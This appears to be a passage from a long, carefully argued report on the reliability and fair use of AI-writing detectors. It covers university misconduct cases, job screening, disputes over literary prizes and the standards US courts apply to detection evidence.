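Universities in England and Wales usually decide accusations of AI use on the balance of probability, so misconduct must be more likely than not. A detector's flag can meet that standard too easily. If a detector catches 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, a flag alone meets the standard once just over 1% of essays are AI-written, although nearly half of the flagged students would be innocent at that rate. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) therefore advises universities to weigh a detector's result against other evidence.

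Students accused of using AI can be left to prove that they did not, as happened at Australian Catholic University. In *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, Bergin (2025) reported for the broadcaster ABC that students heard of allegations at the end of the semester, had little time to respond, and then waited months for an outcome. Integrity officers asked them for handwritten notes and internet search histories to rule out AI use. The university says it no longer makes these requests. One nursing student waited six months to be cleared, during which her transcript read "results withheld". She believes this is partly why she did not get a graduate job.

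The university told the ABC that it immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's result was the only evidence. Emails and documents obtained by the ABC indicate that staff regularly relied on the report alone. The paramedic student's account also conflicts with the university's, since he sent in dozens of pages of evidence to contest what he says was a single report.

At Adelphi University, a professor found a student responsible before anyone had properly weighed his reply. According to *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), the court decision that ended the case, the professor reported Newby on 20 November 2024, and Newby sent written objections the same day. His parents had run the essay through two other detectors, which put the chance of AI authorship at 0%. On 3 December the academic integrity officer notified him that the professor had found him responsible, and ordered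 him to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or have his registration put on hold.

The professor wrote to Newby that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, but that its system apparently "defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again".

Oral questioning can also go wrong. One student in the OIA's cases said their memory of the coursework had faded by the time they had to defend it. The university had shared none of its evidence beforehand, and the examiners asked about the subject but not about how the student had done the work. Another student, who was not a native English speaker, mentioned in an oral examination that they had looked up synonyms on Google. The panel treated this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the OIA read the full transcript and found no such admission. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem,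 2026) uses the case to argue that detection treats international students unfairly. However, the OIA accepted the panel's separate finding that this student had too much help from another person.

An accusation can harm a student even if the university later drops it. The University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* describes a study based on a 2024 survey at two Australian universities. The study covered misconduct investigations in general, so it can't show whether accusations of AI use are worse than others.

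Many school pupils worry about detectors before anyone has accused them. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) analysed Reddit discussions and found that students brought up AI detectors more often than teachers did (31.9% versus 20.4%). One student described meeting several teachers and school board members to explain how detectors work. The paper treats another post, about a Turnitin score of 96%, as a false positive. Nobody checked who wrote that work, so the post shows a dispute and the student's distress but doesn't establish that the detector was wrong.

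### Appeals

Newby appealed on 5 December 2024. Two days later, the integrity officer who had issued the finding rejected the appeal, saying that a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence sufficient. Newby sued in July 2025, and in January 2026 a state trial court annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to remove it from his record.

New York judges give private universities wide discretion over discipline and ask only whether they acted arbitrarily or broke their own rules, so the court did not decide who wrote the essay or whether Turnitin was right. The judge found that Adelphi had acted arbitrarily and broken its own rules. It had ignored the results from the parents' two detectors, denied Newby an adviser of his choice, and let one person issue the finding and rule on the appeal. She also held that the professor's email undermined the original charge. That reading is generous,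 because in the email the professor mainly criticised the procedure and never said he now believed Newby.

The parents' detector results were not strong evidence of innocence either, because a family, like an accuser, can keep trying detectors until one gives the desired answer. But the university's own rules promised a "meaningful opportunity to be heard", so it had to consider the results. Adelphi told Newsday that it was evaluating the decision.

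Most of the OIA's criticisms were also about procedure. In the case of the autistic student, the OIA accepted that the panel had engaged with the essay and hadn't relied on the detector alone. It upheld the complaint because the panel had neglected the student's planning notes, hadn't shared some of the other essays it used for comparison, and had given inadequate reasons. When the university reconsidered the case, it found no misconduct. The detector had flagged the student once before, and the university had accepted then that the student hadn't used AI. If the student's writing style triggered both flags, the second flag added very little evidence of AI use.

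Some students win appeals without going to an ombudsman or a court. In *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, Wallace (2026) reported in October that a University of Houston-Downtown student had successfully appealed an F given for supposedly AI-generated work.

### How many accusations there are, and how many fail

Britain has the best data on proven cases. Universities there confirmed 5.1 cases of cheating with AI per 1,000 students in 2023–24, up from 1.6 the year before, according to a Guardian investigation reported in NDTV's *Nearly 7,000 UK University Students Caught Cheating Using AI*. The Guardian asked 155 universities, and 131 responded.

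Figures on failed accusations are scarcer, and universities seem to count them differently. Times Higher Education's *Student AI cheating cases soar at UK universities* reports that Queen Mary, University of London had 89 suspected cases in 2023–24 and penalised all 89. The University of Glasgow had 130 suspected cases and had so far imposed 78 penalties, with other investigations still open. A university that records a case only once it has strong evidence will drop few cases, so Queen Mary's figure doesn't necessarily mean its teachers are better at spotting AI.

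Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents that the ABC saw. The university called those figures "substantially overstated". It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals and that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI.

These percentages are hard to reconcile. If only 10% of referrals did not involve AI, and those made up half of the confirmed breaches, the university confirmed at most about 20% of all referrals. It dismissed another quarter, which leaves more than half unexplained. Either the documented share of referrals involving AI is too high, or many cases ended in some other way, perhaps with a warning.

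Few disputes reach the ombudsman. In 2025 the OIA received 4,234 complaints, of which 5%, or roughly 210, concerned academic discipline of any kind. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the OIA rejected 61% of the academic discipline complaints it closed, and generative AI had "not been an area of rapid growth" in its work. This could mean that universities mostly handle AI cases fairly or, as the OIA suggests, that students who receive a light penalty or a chance to learn from the mistake are less likely to complain.

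None of these figures measures how often students are falsely accused. Universities drop some cases against students who did use AI because they can't prove it, and some innocent students accept a penalty because contesting it would take months.

### The case for detection

Far more students use AI against the rules than universities catch. About one British student in 200 was found to have broken the rules with AI in 2023–24. In the 2026 survey cited by Do, 12% of undergraduates said they put AI-generated text straight into assessed work. Some of them may have had permission, and AI use has grown since 2024, but the gap is too wide for these reasons to explain fully.

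Honest students can lose out to those who use AI against the rules, most clearly when places are limited. In the admissions study by Isley and colleagues, 56% of applicants in 2025 submitted at least one essay that GPTZero labelled AI-written with high confidence, although every applicant had signed a statement that they had not used AI. Essay quality rose after ChatGPT's release, mainly in grammar, style and clarity, so applicants who obeyed the rule had to compete with essays polished with AI.

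Without detectors, teachers still form suspicions about who wrote what. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate up to 100 essays each, half of them probably AI-written, on a scale from "very likely human" to "very likely AI". Given one AI essay and one human essay, an officer would rate the AI essay as more suspicious about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Nearly a third of the essays that the officers placed on the AI side of the scale were human-written according to GPTZero. The study used GPTZero's labels as the answer key, so some of the apparent mistakes may be the detector's, but its low error rate on essays from before ChatGPT makes that unlikely for most of them.

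Those suspicions may have led to some applicants being rejected. The admissions office didn't screen essays with any detector, yet in 2023 and 2024 each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5-point fall in the chance of admission, after the researchers adjusted for about 400 other characteristics. In the experiment, officers also gave lower marks to essays they believed were AI-written, even after the researchers allowed for the essays' quality and for whether GPTZero had labelled them AI. An honest applicant whose style resembles AI writing could lose marks this way without being accused, and so have no chance to respond. After seeing the results, the programme overhauled its admissions process.

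Much of the argument against detectors also relies on tests of old tools. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) calls detection too weak to support misconduct cases. It cites a test by Weber-Wulff and colleagues in which all 14 tools had an accuracy below 80%, and the 2023 study of essays by non-native English speakers, which Goldbach also cites. How far those results apply to an accusation depends on which tool the university used and when. The best current detectors wrongly flag far fewer human texts, so the older results are a poor reason to dismiss a flag from Pangram or GPTZero in late 2026.

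A flag can also prompt a proper inquiry. In October 2026, Dartmouth College's provost, Santiago Schnell, resigned after a detector flagged his writing and a faculty committee investigated. *Dartmouth provost resigns after AI detector flags his writing* (Williams, 2026) reports that the committee found he had used AI to meaningfully alter his writing and had not been forthcoming about it.

Better accuracy on wholly human and wholly AI-made texts doesn't establish whether a student's use of AI was allowed. Karr, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had AI lightly edit published abstracts, as many course rules permit. Detectors flagged 38 to 80% of the edited versions, but fewer than 4% of AI rewrites that had been run through a program that disguises AI text. A student who openly uses AI to tidy up a draft may therefore be more likely to be flagged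 than one who cheats and disguises the AI text.

### What universities do now

Australian Catholic University stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective. Internal documents show that the university had known of problems with the tool for more than a year. Disputes continued, and in September 2025 a student complained online of being accused of using AI because of how they had worded a patient's heart rate.

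Other universities keep the detector but treat its score only as a reason to look further. Turnitin says its result should not be the sole basis for action against a student. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* calls it an "erroneous assumption" that a high score automatically leads to an allegation. In practice, the threshold for an allegation can be low. The student union, UMSU, describes a student whose hearing lasted about five minutes. The panel asked only whether the student could think of a reason for the flag, remarked that the technology was unreliable, and dropped the allegation the following week. An informal conversation could have settled the matter without an allegation.

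Drafts and oral questioning can provide evidence that doesn't depend on style. The OIA recommends asking for notes and earlier versions, and letting students explain how they worked. If the university relies on a file's metadata, it should say what it thinks the metadata shows and let the student respond. These checks have limits, because a student can copy out a chatbot's essay by hand or learn it well enough to answer questions about it, and an honest student may have kept no drafts. They work better if the teacher asks for drafts when setting the assignment and questions the student soon after it is due.

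A growing number of universities and regulators want assessments that don't depend on detecting AI. The University of Sydney divides assessments into two "lanes", one of which allows AI. Its post *False flags and broken trust* presents the new framework in the context of false accusations elsewhere. Danny Liu, who helped develop the two-lane system, told the ABC that the aim is to verify that students are learning, not to catch them cheating.

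England's regulator, the Office for Students, moved in the same direction in November 2026. Research it published with the charity Advance HE, which drew on 244 staff and 91 students, found that students could use AI to complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard, sometimes in minutes, according to Goldbach. Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) reports that the regulator expects "secure" assessments, which in many cases will mean testing students without AI.

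Supervised tests protect honest students from cheating classmates and false accusations. But an exam of a few hours can't measure how well a student researches and revises a long piece of work. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* warns that blanket bans on AI can exclude students who depend on assistive technology. Universities that keep the long essay will still have to decide what to do when a teacher doubts that a student wrote one.

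## Hiring, publishing and literary prizes

Employers and editors use the same detectors and chatbots as universities, usually with fewer rules about how to act on the results. A student can normally appeal against a finding, but a job applicant may get a standard rejection that never mentions AI. Disputes over literary prizes are better documented because organisers have to defend their choice of winner in public. In 2026, the organisers of two prizes investigated claims that AI had written the winning story.

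### Screening job applications

A tailored cover letter used to show that an applicant had made an effort. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) examined 5 million letters on Freelancer, an online marketplace for contract work, and found that applicants whose letters engaged with the content of the job were more likely to get a callback. In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes tailored letters. In the experiments in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, giving ChatGPT to job applicants and entrepreneurs made employers and investors 4 to 9% less accurate at screening them, although it raised accuracy in some settings.

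Detector companies now sell their tools to employers to help them deal with AI-written applications. Pangram's *AI Cover Letter Checker* (2026) describes hiring managers overwhelmed by letters from "auto-apply" bots, but adds that using AI to check grammar shouldn't necessarily disqualify a candidate.

Nobody knows how many employers run such checks. ResumeGeni's *AI Detection Tools Recruiters Actually Use in 2026* (2026) notes that most adoption figures come from the companies selling the tools. It found no documented score for AI writing in any major applicant-tracking system, the software that stores and sorts applications. Jobscan also reports that these systems score how well an application matches the job. Both companies sell résumé services, so they too have a commercial interest in what they tell applicants.

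Surveys give a better picture of employers' attitudes than of their practice. Resume Genius, a résumé company, surveyed 1,500 American hiring managers and team members in 2026. It found that 58% said they had encountered AI-generated résumés or cover letters, and 82% were concerned about candidates using AI. Most used AI in recruitment themselves, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (2026). In a TopResume survey of 600 hiring managers, cited by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, nearly 20% said they would reject a candidate over an AI-generated résumé or letter. Respondents may not act as they say they would, and those who reported encountering AI-generated applications may only have suspected that AI was used.

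The digital PR agency Reboot Online scanned 100 of its recent job applications for AI-written text. *Employers concerned as 61% of applicants use AI for job applications* (2025) describes the scan, which counted flagged applications but could not confirm how the applicants wrote their letters.

If AI-written letters are as common as these figures suggest, most flags from a good detector will be right. But an employer learns little about the applicant from a correct flag, because someone who used AI to tidy up a true account of their experience may get the same label as someone who used it to make up their experience. A commentator quoted by CPA Practice Advisor recommends live problem-solving, structured interviews and real work samples, which test the applicant more directly.

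In video interviews, a candidate's face or voice may also be synthetic. In the Resume Genius survey, 17% of respondents said they had caught candidates using deepfakes. That figure excludes the deepfakes they missed and may include genuine candidates with a poor connection. The main public tests of chatbots on video used crisis footage and online clips, so they don't measure how often chatbots misjudge recorded interviews. Meeting the candidate in person before making an offer is a more reliable check than asking a chatbot.

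### How suspicion changes a hiring decision

In *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) found that participants in experiments rated employees who got help from AI as lazier, less competent and less diligent than those who got other help or none. In a hiring task with real incentives, participants who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to hire people who did. The researchers published the work in 2025 as *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*.

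*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) reports three online experiments in which participants read texts by mock freelance writers, said whether they suspected AI use, ranked the quality of the writing and decided whether the writer should be hired. Writers suspected of using AI were ranked lower on quality and were less likely to be hired, whatever their demographic group, and there was some evidence that suspicion harmed certain groups more. Because participants formed their own suspicions, weak writing may explain part of this link by causing both the suspicion and the rejection.

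Innovation Growth Lab's *The Impact of AI Usage on Recruitment Judgment* describes a planned field experiment with real openings for research assistants. It will vary whether a cover letter was written with AI and, separately, whether recruiters believe it was, so it could distinguish the effects of the two. A similar experiment by PhD candidates at Tilburg University told recruiters which letters applicants had written with AI, according to SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market*. However, that experiment used ChatGPT 3.5, and it gave recruiters accurate information, whereas a detector can be wrong. None of these experiments measures how often real employers reject people because their applications were flagged as AI-written.

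Avoiding AI can also hurt an applicant's chances. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that AI screening tools favour applications written by some models, regardless of the candidate's quality. A manager may therefore penalise an applicant for the same AI writing that helped them pass the software screening.

### Writers who lost work after a flag

The best-known cases of lost work involve freelance writers, whose clients can drop them without a formal dismissal. Kimberly Gasuras, a local journalist in Ohio, wrote blog posts for companies through a platform called WritersAccess. In mid-2023 the platform told her it had flagged her work. Germain's *AI Detectors Get It Wrong. Writers Are Being Fired Anyway* reports that she lost the job. She says she doesn't use AI, and she told Gizmodo she got only one warning. Mind Matters (2024) summarises a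 similar case from the same investigation, in which an employer's detector flagged a copywriter. Both accounts rest mainly on the writers' own word, and both date from a time when detectors were much worse.

Authory's *How AI detectors are destroying livelihoods* describes a third case, that of a writer called Michael. His main client ran his recent articles through a detector, and it gave a 95% likelihood that they were AI-written. The client then checked his older articles, many from before ChatGPT was widely available, and got between 65% and 95%. Those older articles were almost certainly human-written, so the high scores showed that the detector was unreliable on Michael's style. The client treated them as further proof of guilt and ended the contract immediately. Michael shared the full Google Docs history of his work but didn't get the client back. The account comes from a company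 blog and doesn't give Michael's surname, so outsiders can't check it.

Wrong flags can also block publication. In PR Daily's *My op-ed was flagged as AI. It wasn't*, a writer describes how an opinion piece was flagged as AI-made even though it came out of messy collaboration between people.

Some editors have had stronger evidence of AI use than a detection score. According to ThePrint, the New York Times dropped a freelance journalist who admitted using AI to write a book review.

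### What the law requires

In the European Union, employers generally can't leave a rejection to software alone. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) notes that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts certain decisions made solely by automated means. Article 22 covers those with legal or similarly significant effects, and the regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example. Employers can still automate a decision if a contract requires it or the person has explicitly consented, but they must then let the person obtain human review, give their side and contest the decision. EU or national law can also authorise automated decisions.

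A manager who simply clicks "reject" whenever a detector flags a letter may not satisfy this rule. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score counted as an automated decision because lenders relied heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a detector's score. The GDPR also lets freelancers ask a client for the personal data it holds about them, which would normally include any detector score attached to their name.

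The EU's AI Act adds duties, including human oversight, for high-risk systems such as software that filters job applications. These duties phase in over several years.

American law offers less protection against an honest mistake. It has no federal equivalent of Article 22, and private employers can usually drop a worker for a mistaken reason unless a contract or a specific law, such as a ban on discrimination, prevents it. Jobscan warns that filtering applicants with detectors could create liability under rules including New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a bias audit and advance notice for tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring. The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and ethnic groups, so a tool that is often wrong about who wrote a letter could still pass. Virginia's legislature passed a bill against AI discrimination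 in 2025, but the governor vetoed it, according to Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*.

Human reviewers can be swayed by an AI's judgment. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants tended to follow biased recommendations from a simulated AI system. Seeing "95% AI" before reading a letter may similarly influence how a manager judges it.

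### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The Commonwealth Short Story Prize is open to unpublished fiction and received 7,806 entries in 2026. On 12 May the British literary magazine Granta published the five regional winners, as it had every year since 2012. The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. The story follows a man after he tries and fails to kill his wife, according to *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026).

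Within days, readers were posting screenshots of lines they thought a chatbot had written. Lovelace's *Story award rejects claim winner used AI, despite mounting evidence* quotes the writer Nabeel Qureshi, who called the story "ChatGPT-generated" and said that "not x, but y" sentences were everywhere. The detector Pangram labelled the story's opening paragraphs AI-generated. Another detector, Hive, rated Nazir's author photograph 99.9% likely to be AI-made, but an AI-made portrait would not show whether AI wrote the story.

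The suspicion soon spread to other writers. Kejera, who was shortlisted in 2020, objects that someone ran every winning story since 2012 through Pangram without the writers' permission. Pangram flagged at least some AI use in Nazir's story and in stories by two other writers. Aruparayil, whose story it classed as partly AI-generated, says in The Independent's *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize* that the story "has had only human hands and eyes on it". The clean results for the other winners suggest that Pangram doesn't routinely flag Commonwealth fiction, but they don't show how any of the three writers worked.

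On 19 May Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing (2026), said that the magazine had shown the story to Claude and asked whether it was AI-generated. Claude replied that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". It then pointed to a few passages that didn't fit the pattern, including a morning greeting and a paragraph about an acre of land. Claude suggested that if the story had a human core, it lay in those passages, and AI had elaborated around them.

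Claude's verdict was weaker than it sounds. Granta didn't say which model it used. In the test of 15 language models, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged about 6% of human texts, and those were mostly short answers and articles, not literary fiction. "Not unaided" could mean anything from an AI-generated draft to light correction by software. The attempt to locate a human core was even more speculative, because models given a question without further guidance often treat AI-like wording as evidence that the ideas came from AI too.

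Rausing, more cautious than the headlines, wrote that the judges might have rewarded "an instance of AI plagiarism", but that "we don't yet know, and perhaps we never will know". She said that, beyond human hunches, AI was the most efficient tool for revealing AI writing, and that its criticism of these writers might itself reflect bias. Many people mocked the magazine for asking a chatbot. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) compared it to a line from a Trinidadian calypso, "himself to himself".

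### How the Commonwealth Foundation cleared the winners

The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, initially relied on the writers' word. In *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026), its director-general, Razmi Farook, wrote that all the shortlisted writers had said they used no AI, and that the prize had to operate on a "principle of trust" until a reliable detection method existed. Literary Hub's *Everyone is an AI Cop Now* pointed out that the entry rules had no clause about AI. They required only that the story be the writer's own original work, so it is debatable whether they allowed editing tools.

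The Foundation then investigated for a month. In *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (22 June 2026), Farook said staff had interviewed all the regional winners and examined working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. The Foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". About a week later it named Nazir the overall winner.

The Foundation didn't use any AI detectors, citing concerns about consent and the ownership of unpublished work. Those concerns are a good reason not to upload thousands of entries to a company's server, but a much less convincing reason not to check the five winning stories, which Granta had already put online and strangers had already tested.

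Nazir's way of writing complicates any check for AI use. He told The Observer that because of health conditions he uses speech-to-text "followed by minimal keyboard editing", according to RealClearBooks' *Don't Sleep on Readers* (2026), which raises the question of whether a language model could have cleaned up the dictation. In the announcement video, he described dictating six or seven drafts on a phone and refining them line by line (Repeating Islands, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*, 2026). Both descriptions can be true, since a writer can revise by dictating a line again. But some dictation software also rewrites what a person says, and a writer may not think of that as using AI.

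Granta ended its partnership with the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. According to ITWeb Africa's *AI authorship ends Granta's partnership with Commonwealth short story*, the magazine's board decided to stop entering publishing partnerships in which it lacks editorial control, though the stories would stay on its website. Kevin Jared Hosein, a former winner from Trinidad, supported the decision. Granta could make it without determining who wrote the story, because the affair had shown the risk of publishing work that its editors hadn't chosen.

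### "Just a few months early"

Desai and colleagues defended Granta in December 2026, writing that it "was not naive, but just a few months early". They meant that asking a chatbot now works about as well as using a trained detector. They did not conclude that Nazir had used AI, and noted in a footnote that Nazir was cleared and the story won the overall prize.

Their results support that claim about the method, but being "a few months early" also means that Granta used a model whose reliability on such fiction nobody had established. Even an excellent error rate is an average over many texts, whereas Granta had one story, chosen because readers already found its style suspicious. Claude's judgment of the same style adds little to that suspicion. The researchers also define AI prose so broadly that a dictated and automatically corrected story could count as "AI" even when its author and the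 prize would both call it human.

### The Caine Prize

Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing in October 2026 for "The Blue Fighter". Days later The Atlantic published Vauhini Vara's article "Yet Another Literary Prizewinner Seems to Be AI". Pangram had labelled the whole story AI-generated except for an excerpt from another writer's poem.

Kundizeza denied using AI and said that the story drew on his family's life during Zimbabwe's economic crisis. He also rejected the suggestion that differences from his earlier work were suspicious, arguing that writers can change style or improve over five years (Mutsaka, 2026, *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*).

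The Atlantic defended its article by telling NPR that Pangram had classified all 25 previous winners' stories as entirely human, and that it was therefore in the public interest to raise the possibility that the tool was right (*A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award*, 2026). Most of those winners wrote before ChatGPT existed, so their stories are a sensible check on whether Pangram mistakes prizewinning African fiction for AI. But a tool with a false-positive rate as high as about 11% could plausibly make no errors on 25 stories, so the comparison alone can't support an accusation. Pangram's much larger tests give stronger evidence of a low error rate, though mostly on other kinds of writing.

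The prize's review took a month. An independent digital forensics investigator analysed the metadata of Kundizeza's drafts, while others interviewed him, the judges and The Shallow Tales Review, which had first published the story. According to the Caine Prize's *Press* page, he produced four Word drafts over up to 27 hours of writing and editing. He worked on the story from April to June 2025 and communicated considerably with the poet who had inspired it. The review "found no evidence" that generative AI had produced the story, and the board confirmed the award on 11 November.

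From 2027, the Caine Prize will require shortlisted writers and publishers who submit stories to make a declaration about AI. It will also give judges guidance and publish its process for reviewing concerns. Mutsaka (2026), in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*, reports that Kundizeza was relieved but thought the affair "not necessary in the first place".

### What drafts can prove

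The organizers of both prizes examined how the story was written rather than its style. Evidence of how a story was written can outweigh a detector's score, but its strength depends on the kind of record.

| Record | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dated draft files | The text had reached this stage by this date | The writer may have pasted or retyped AI text into each draft |
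| Total editing time | Someone had the file open for this long | Where the words came from |
| Detailed version history | The order and pace of typing and revision | A patient person can retype and alter AI text |
| Messages to other people | When the writer was discussing the work, with copies that the writer can't change | Often only the ideas, not the sentences |
| Interview | The writer knows the story and can explain its choices | Someone who planned a story but let AI write it could also do this |

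Kundizeza's communication with the poet is valuable because another person can confirm it. The 27 hours are harder to interpret, because a clock that runs while a file is open counts time spent copying a paragraph from another screen as well as time spent composing one.

Bayes' rule shows why forged drafts matter so much. In an invented example, 5% of a competition's entries are AI-written, and a detector is 90 times as likely to flag an AI-written story as a human-written one. A flagged story then has about an 83% probability of being AI-written. The organisers ask for drafts, which 80% of honest writers can supply. If only 5% of the people who used AI could produce convincing drafts, seeing them lowers the probability to about 23%. If 40% could, it falls only to about 70%. Nobody has measured how often people forge drafts for a prize or how well investigators spot them.

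Neither prize's statement includes the drafts, so readers have to trust the organisers' assessment. The organisers also had an interest in clearing the winners, since an AI-written winner would have embarrassed their judges. The Caine Prize reduced this problem by hiring an outside investigator. Its finding of "no evidence" is more careful than the Commonwealth Foundation's statement that AI "was not used". The reviews were good grounds for letting both awards stand, but only someone who saw a story being written could be certain how it was made.

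In September 2026 the organisers of the Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary award, investigated a novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien and dropped it from their longlist, according to NPR. Orélien denied using AI.

### The charge of racial bias

NPR reported that all the authors accused in the year's prize scandals were nonwhite. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, called this racism and linked it to a long history of racism in publishing. The Radical Books Collective, which organises literary events, described the accusations as "digital lynchings".

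One possible explanation is that the detector is biased. The strongest evidence of such bias comes from tools of 2023, which often flagged essays by people writing in a second language. Kejera cites that research, but NPR notes that most later studies of Pangram found no false positives on such writing. Few studies cover literary fiction from Zimbabwe or Trinidad, so it remains unclear whether the detector is biased against it.

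The choice of whom to check can also introduce bias. If journalists test the winners of a prize for African writers, everyone they accuse will be an African writer, even if the detector treats all groups alike. Readers may then apply different standards to what they find. Kejera objects that critics of both prizes pointed to "formulaic" postcolonial themes or stereotypes about African life as supporting evidence. After rereading every Commonwealth winner since 2012, Kejera found shared themes and techniques but no formula.

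A fairer comparison would use the same detector on winning and shortlisted work from many countries, then investigate every flag in the same way. It would still need the writers' consent for unpublished work and would expose more people to accusations that are hard to undo. Kundizeza kept the prize, but he told NPR that some people are still "holding on to that Pangram" result.

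## The standards a detection method must meet in court

A judge has to follow rules of evidence, whereas the organisers of a literary prize can decide what evidence to accept and how much of it to publish. In court, each side can object if the other offers evidence that breaks those rules. In a dispute about an alleged fake, the rules apply both to the suspect item and to the findings of any tool or person that examined it.

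Suppose a warehouse worker sues his employer over a back injury, and the employer offers a phone video of him lifting heavy boxes a week later. The worker says the video is fake. His lawyer uploads it to a chatbot, which replies that it is "92% likely AI-generated", and she wants to present that answer to the jury. The judge must decide whether the jury may see the video and, separately, whether it may hear the chatbot's answer. In an American federal court, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs the video, and Rule 702 is the main standard for the chatbot's answer. Most states have similar rules.

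### A low bar for the video and a higher one for the verdict

Rule 901(a) requires the party offering an item to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party claims. The judge doesn't have to believe that the video is genuine. A colleague's testimony that he filmed the worker in the loading bay on 9 March is normally enough, because the rule lists testimony from a witness with knowledge as an example of sufficient proof. The jury then watches the video, hears the worker deny it, and decides whom to believe.

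Expert opinion must meet a stricter standard. Under Rule 702, the party offering it must show that, more likely than not, the opinion will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable principles and methods reliably applied to the case. The judge decides this before the jury hears the opinion.

Together, the two standards could hurt the worker. The jury might see a fake video because one colleague vouched for it, and never hear about the tool that flagged it. But the standards differ for a good reason, because jurors are used to judging whether a person is lying about having filmed something and have almost no practice judging whether to trust a percentage from software.

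### The Frye and Daubert tests

American courts developed their tests for scientific evidence partly in response to an early lie detector based on blood pressure. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a man accused of murder wanted to offer its result as evidence. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., excluded it because the method had not gained general acceptance in its field. Some state courts, including those of New York and Illinois, still use this test. It is simple to apply, but it can keep out a good new method until the field accepts it, and it offers little protection against a bad method that the field has already accepted.

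The Supreme Court replaced Frye for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a dispute over whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects. It gave judges five factors to consider:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether other experts have reviewed it and journals have published it
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people use it
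- whether the relevant field generally accepts it

A method doesn't need to satisfy all five factors, and judges may consider others. In 1999 the Court extended this approach from scientists to all expert witnesses.

### The "92%" under the Daubert factors

Anyone can test a chatbot by giving it videos of known origin and counting its mistakes. The worker's lawyer would first have to establish which version of the model answered. She would then need a test of that version on similar material, in this case compressed phone footage of an ordinary person indoors. No published test covers today's leading models on video. She could commission one, but the chatbot would have to judge about 300 genuine clips without wrongly flagging any to show with 95% confidence that its false-positive rate is below 1%.

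The judge needs to know how often the model is wrong about videos like this one, and the 92% it wrote about this video doesn't measure that. In the crisis-footage test by Liang and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged AI clips only about twice as often as real ones. If the other evidence put the chance of a fake at 5%, a flag that weak would raise it to about 9%.

Chatbot detection also lacks a recognised standard for the prompt, the settings or the number of frames to supply. The lawyer should at least have saved the original file, the exact model name, the date, the settings, the full conversation and every other attempt. If she asked five chatbots and kept the highest percentage, that figure is not a test result, because she chose it. Even with perfect records, the employer's expert could not repeat the check if the provider retired the model before the trial.

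She should also find out whether the chatbot gives the same answer each time it is asked about the same content. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Deepfakes in Courtrooms* warns that detection tools can give inconsistent results on the same content. If the chatbot answers "92% likely AI-generated" in one conversation and "probably authentic" in the next, the judge has an easy reason to exclude both answers. Consistent answers would help her only a little, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

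Peer review and general acceptance would probably both hurt her case. The research on chatbots and video mostly reports poor results, and OpenAI has told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated, a statement the employer's lawyer would surely quote. In a state that uses the Frye standard, the lack of acceptance among forensic video analysts would be enough to exclude the chatbot's answer.

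Finally, the employer's lawyer needs a witness whom the other side can cross-examine. A chatbot can't take an oath, and a lawyer generally can't be both advocate and witness at the same trial. An assistant who uploaded the file could describe what she typed and what the chatbot answered, but not why anyone should believe the answer. An expert could testify, but would need to understand the method and be able to defend it. Rule 703 lets experts rely on material that the jury could not otherwise hear, provided that others in their field would reasonably rely on it too, and few forensic analysts would say that a chatbot's verdict meets that test. Using a chatbot also gives the other side a reason to attack the expert's testimony, as happened in the multimillion-dollar lawsuit described in CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*.

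The chatbot's verdict on this video would therefore almost certainly fail. A verdict on text could do better, because the best chatbots made very few false accusations in the study by Desai and colleagues. A party that used the same model version and prompt on a long English document could cite a large test with a measured error rate, which is more than many traditional forensic methods could offer for decades. The party would still need an expert to present the result. It would also need evidence that the test documents resembled the disputed one, because a study of essays and news articles is a weak guide to errors on contracts or witness statements.

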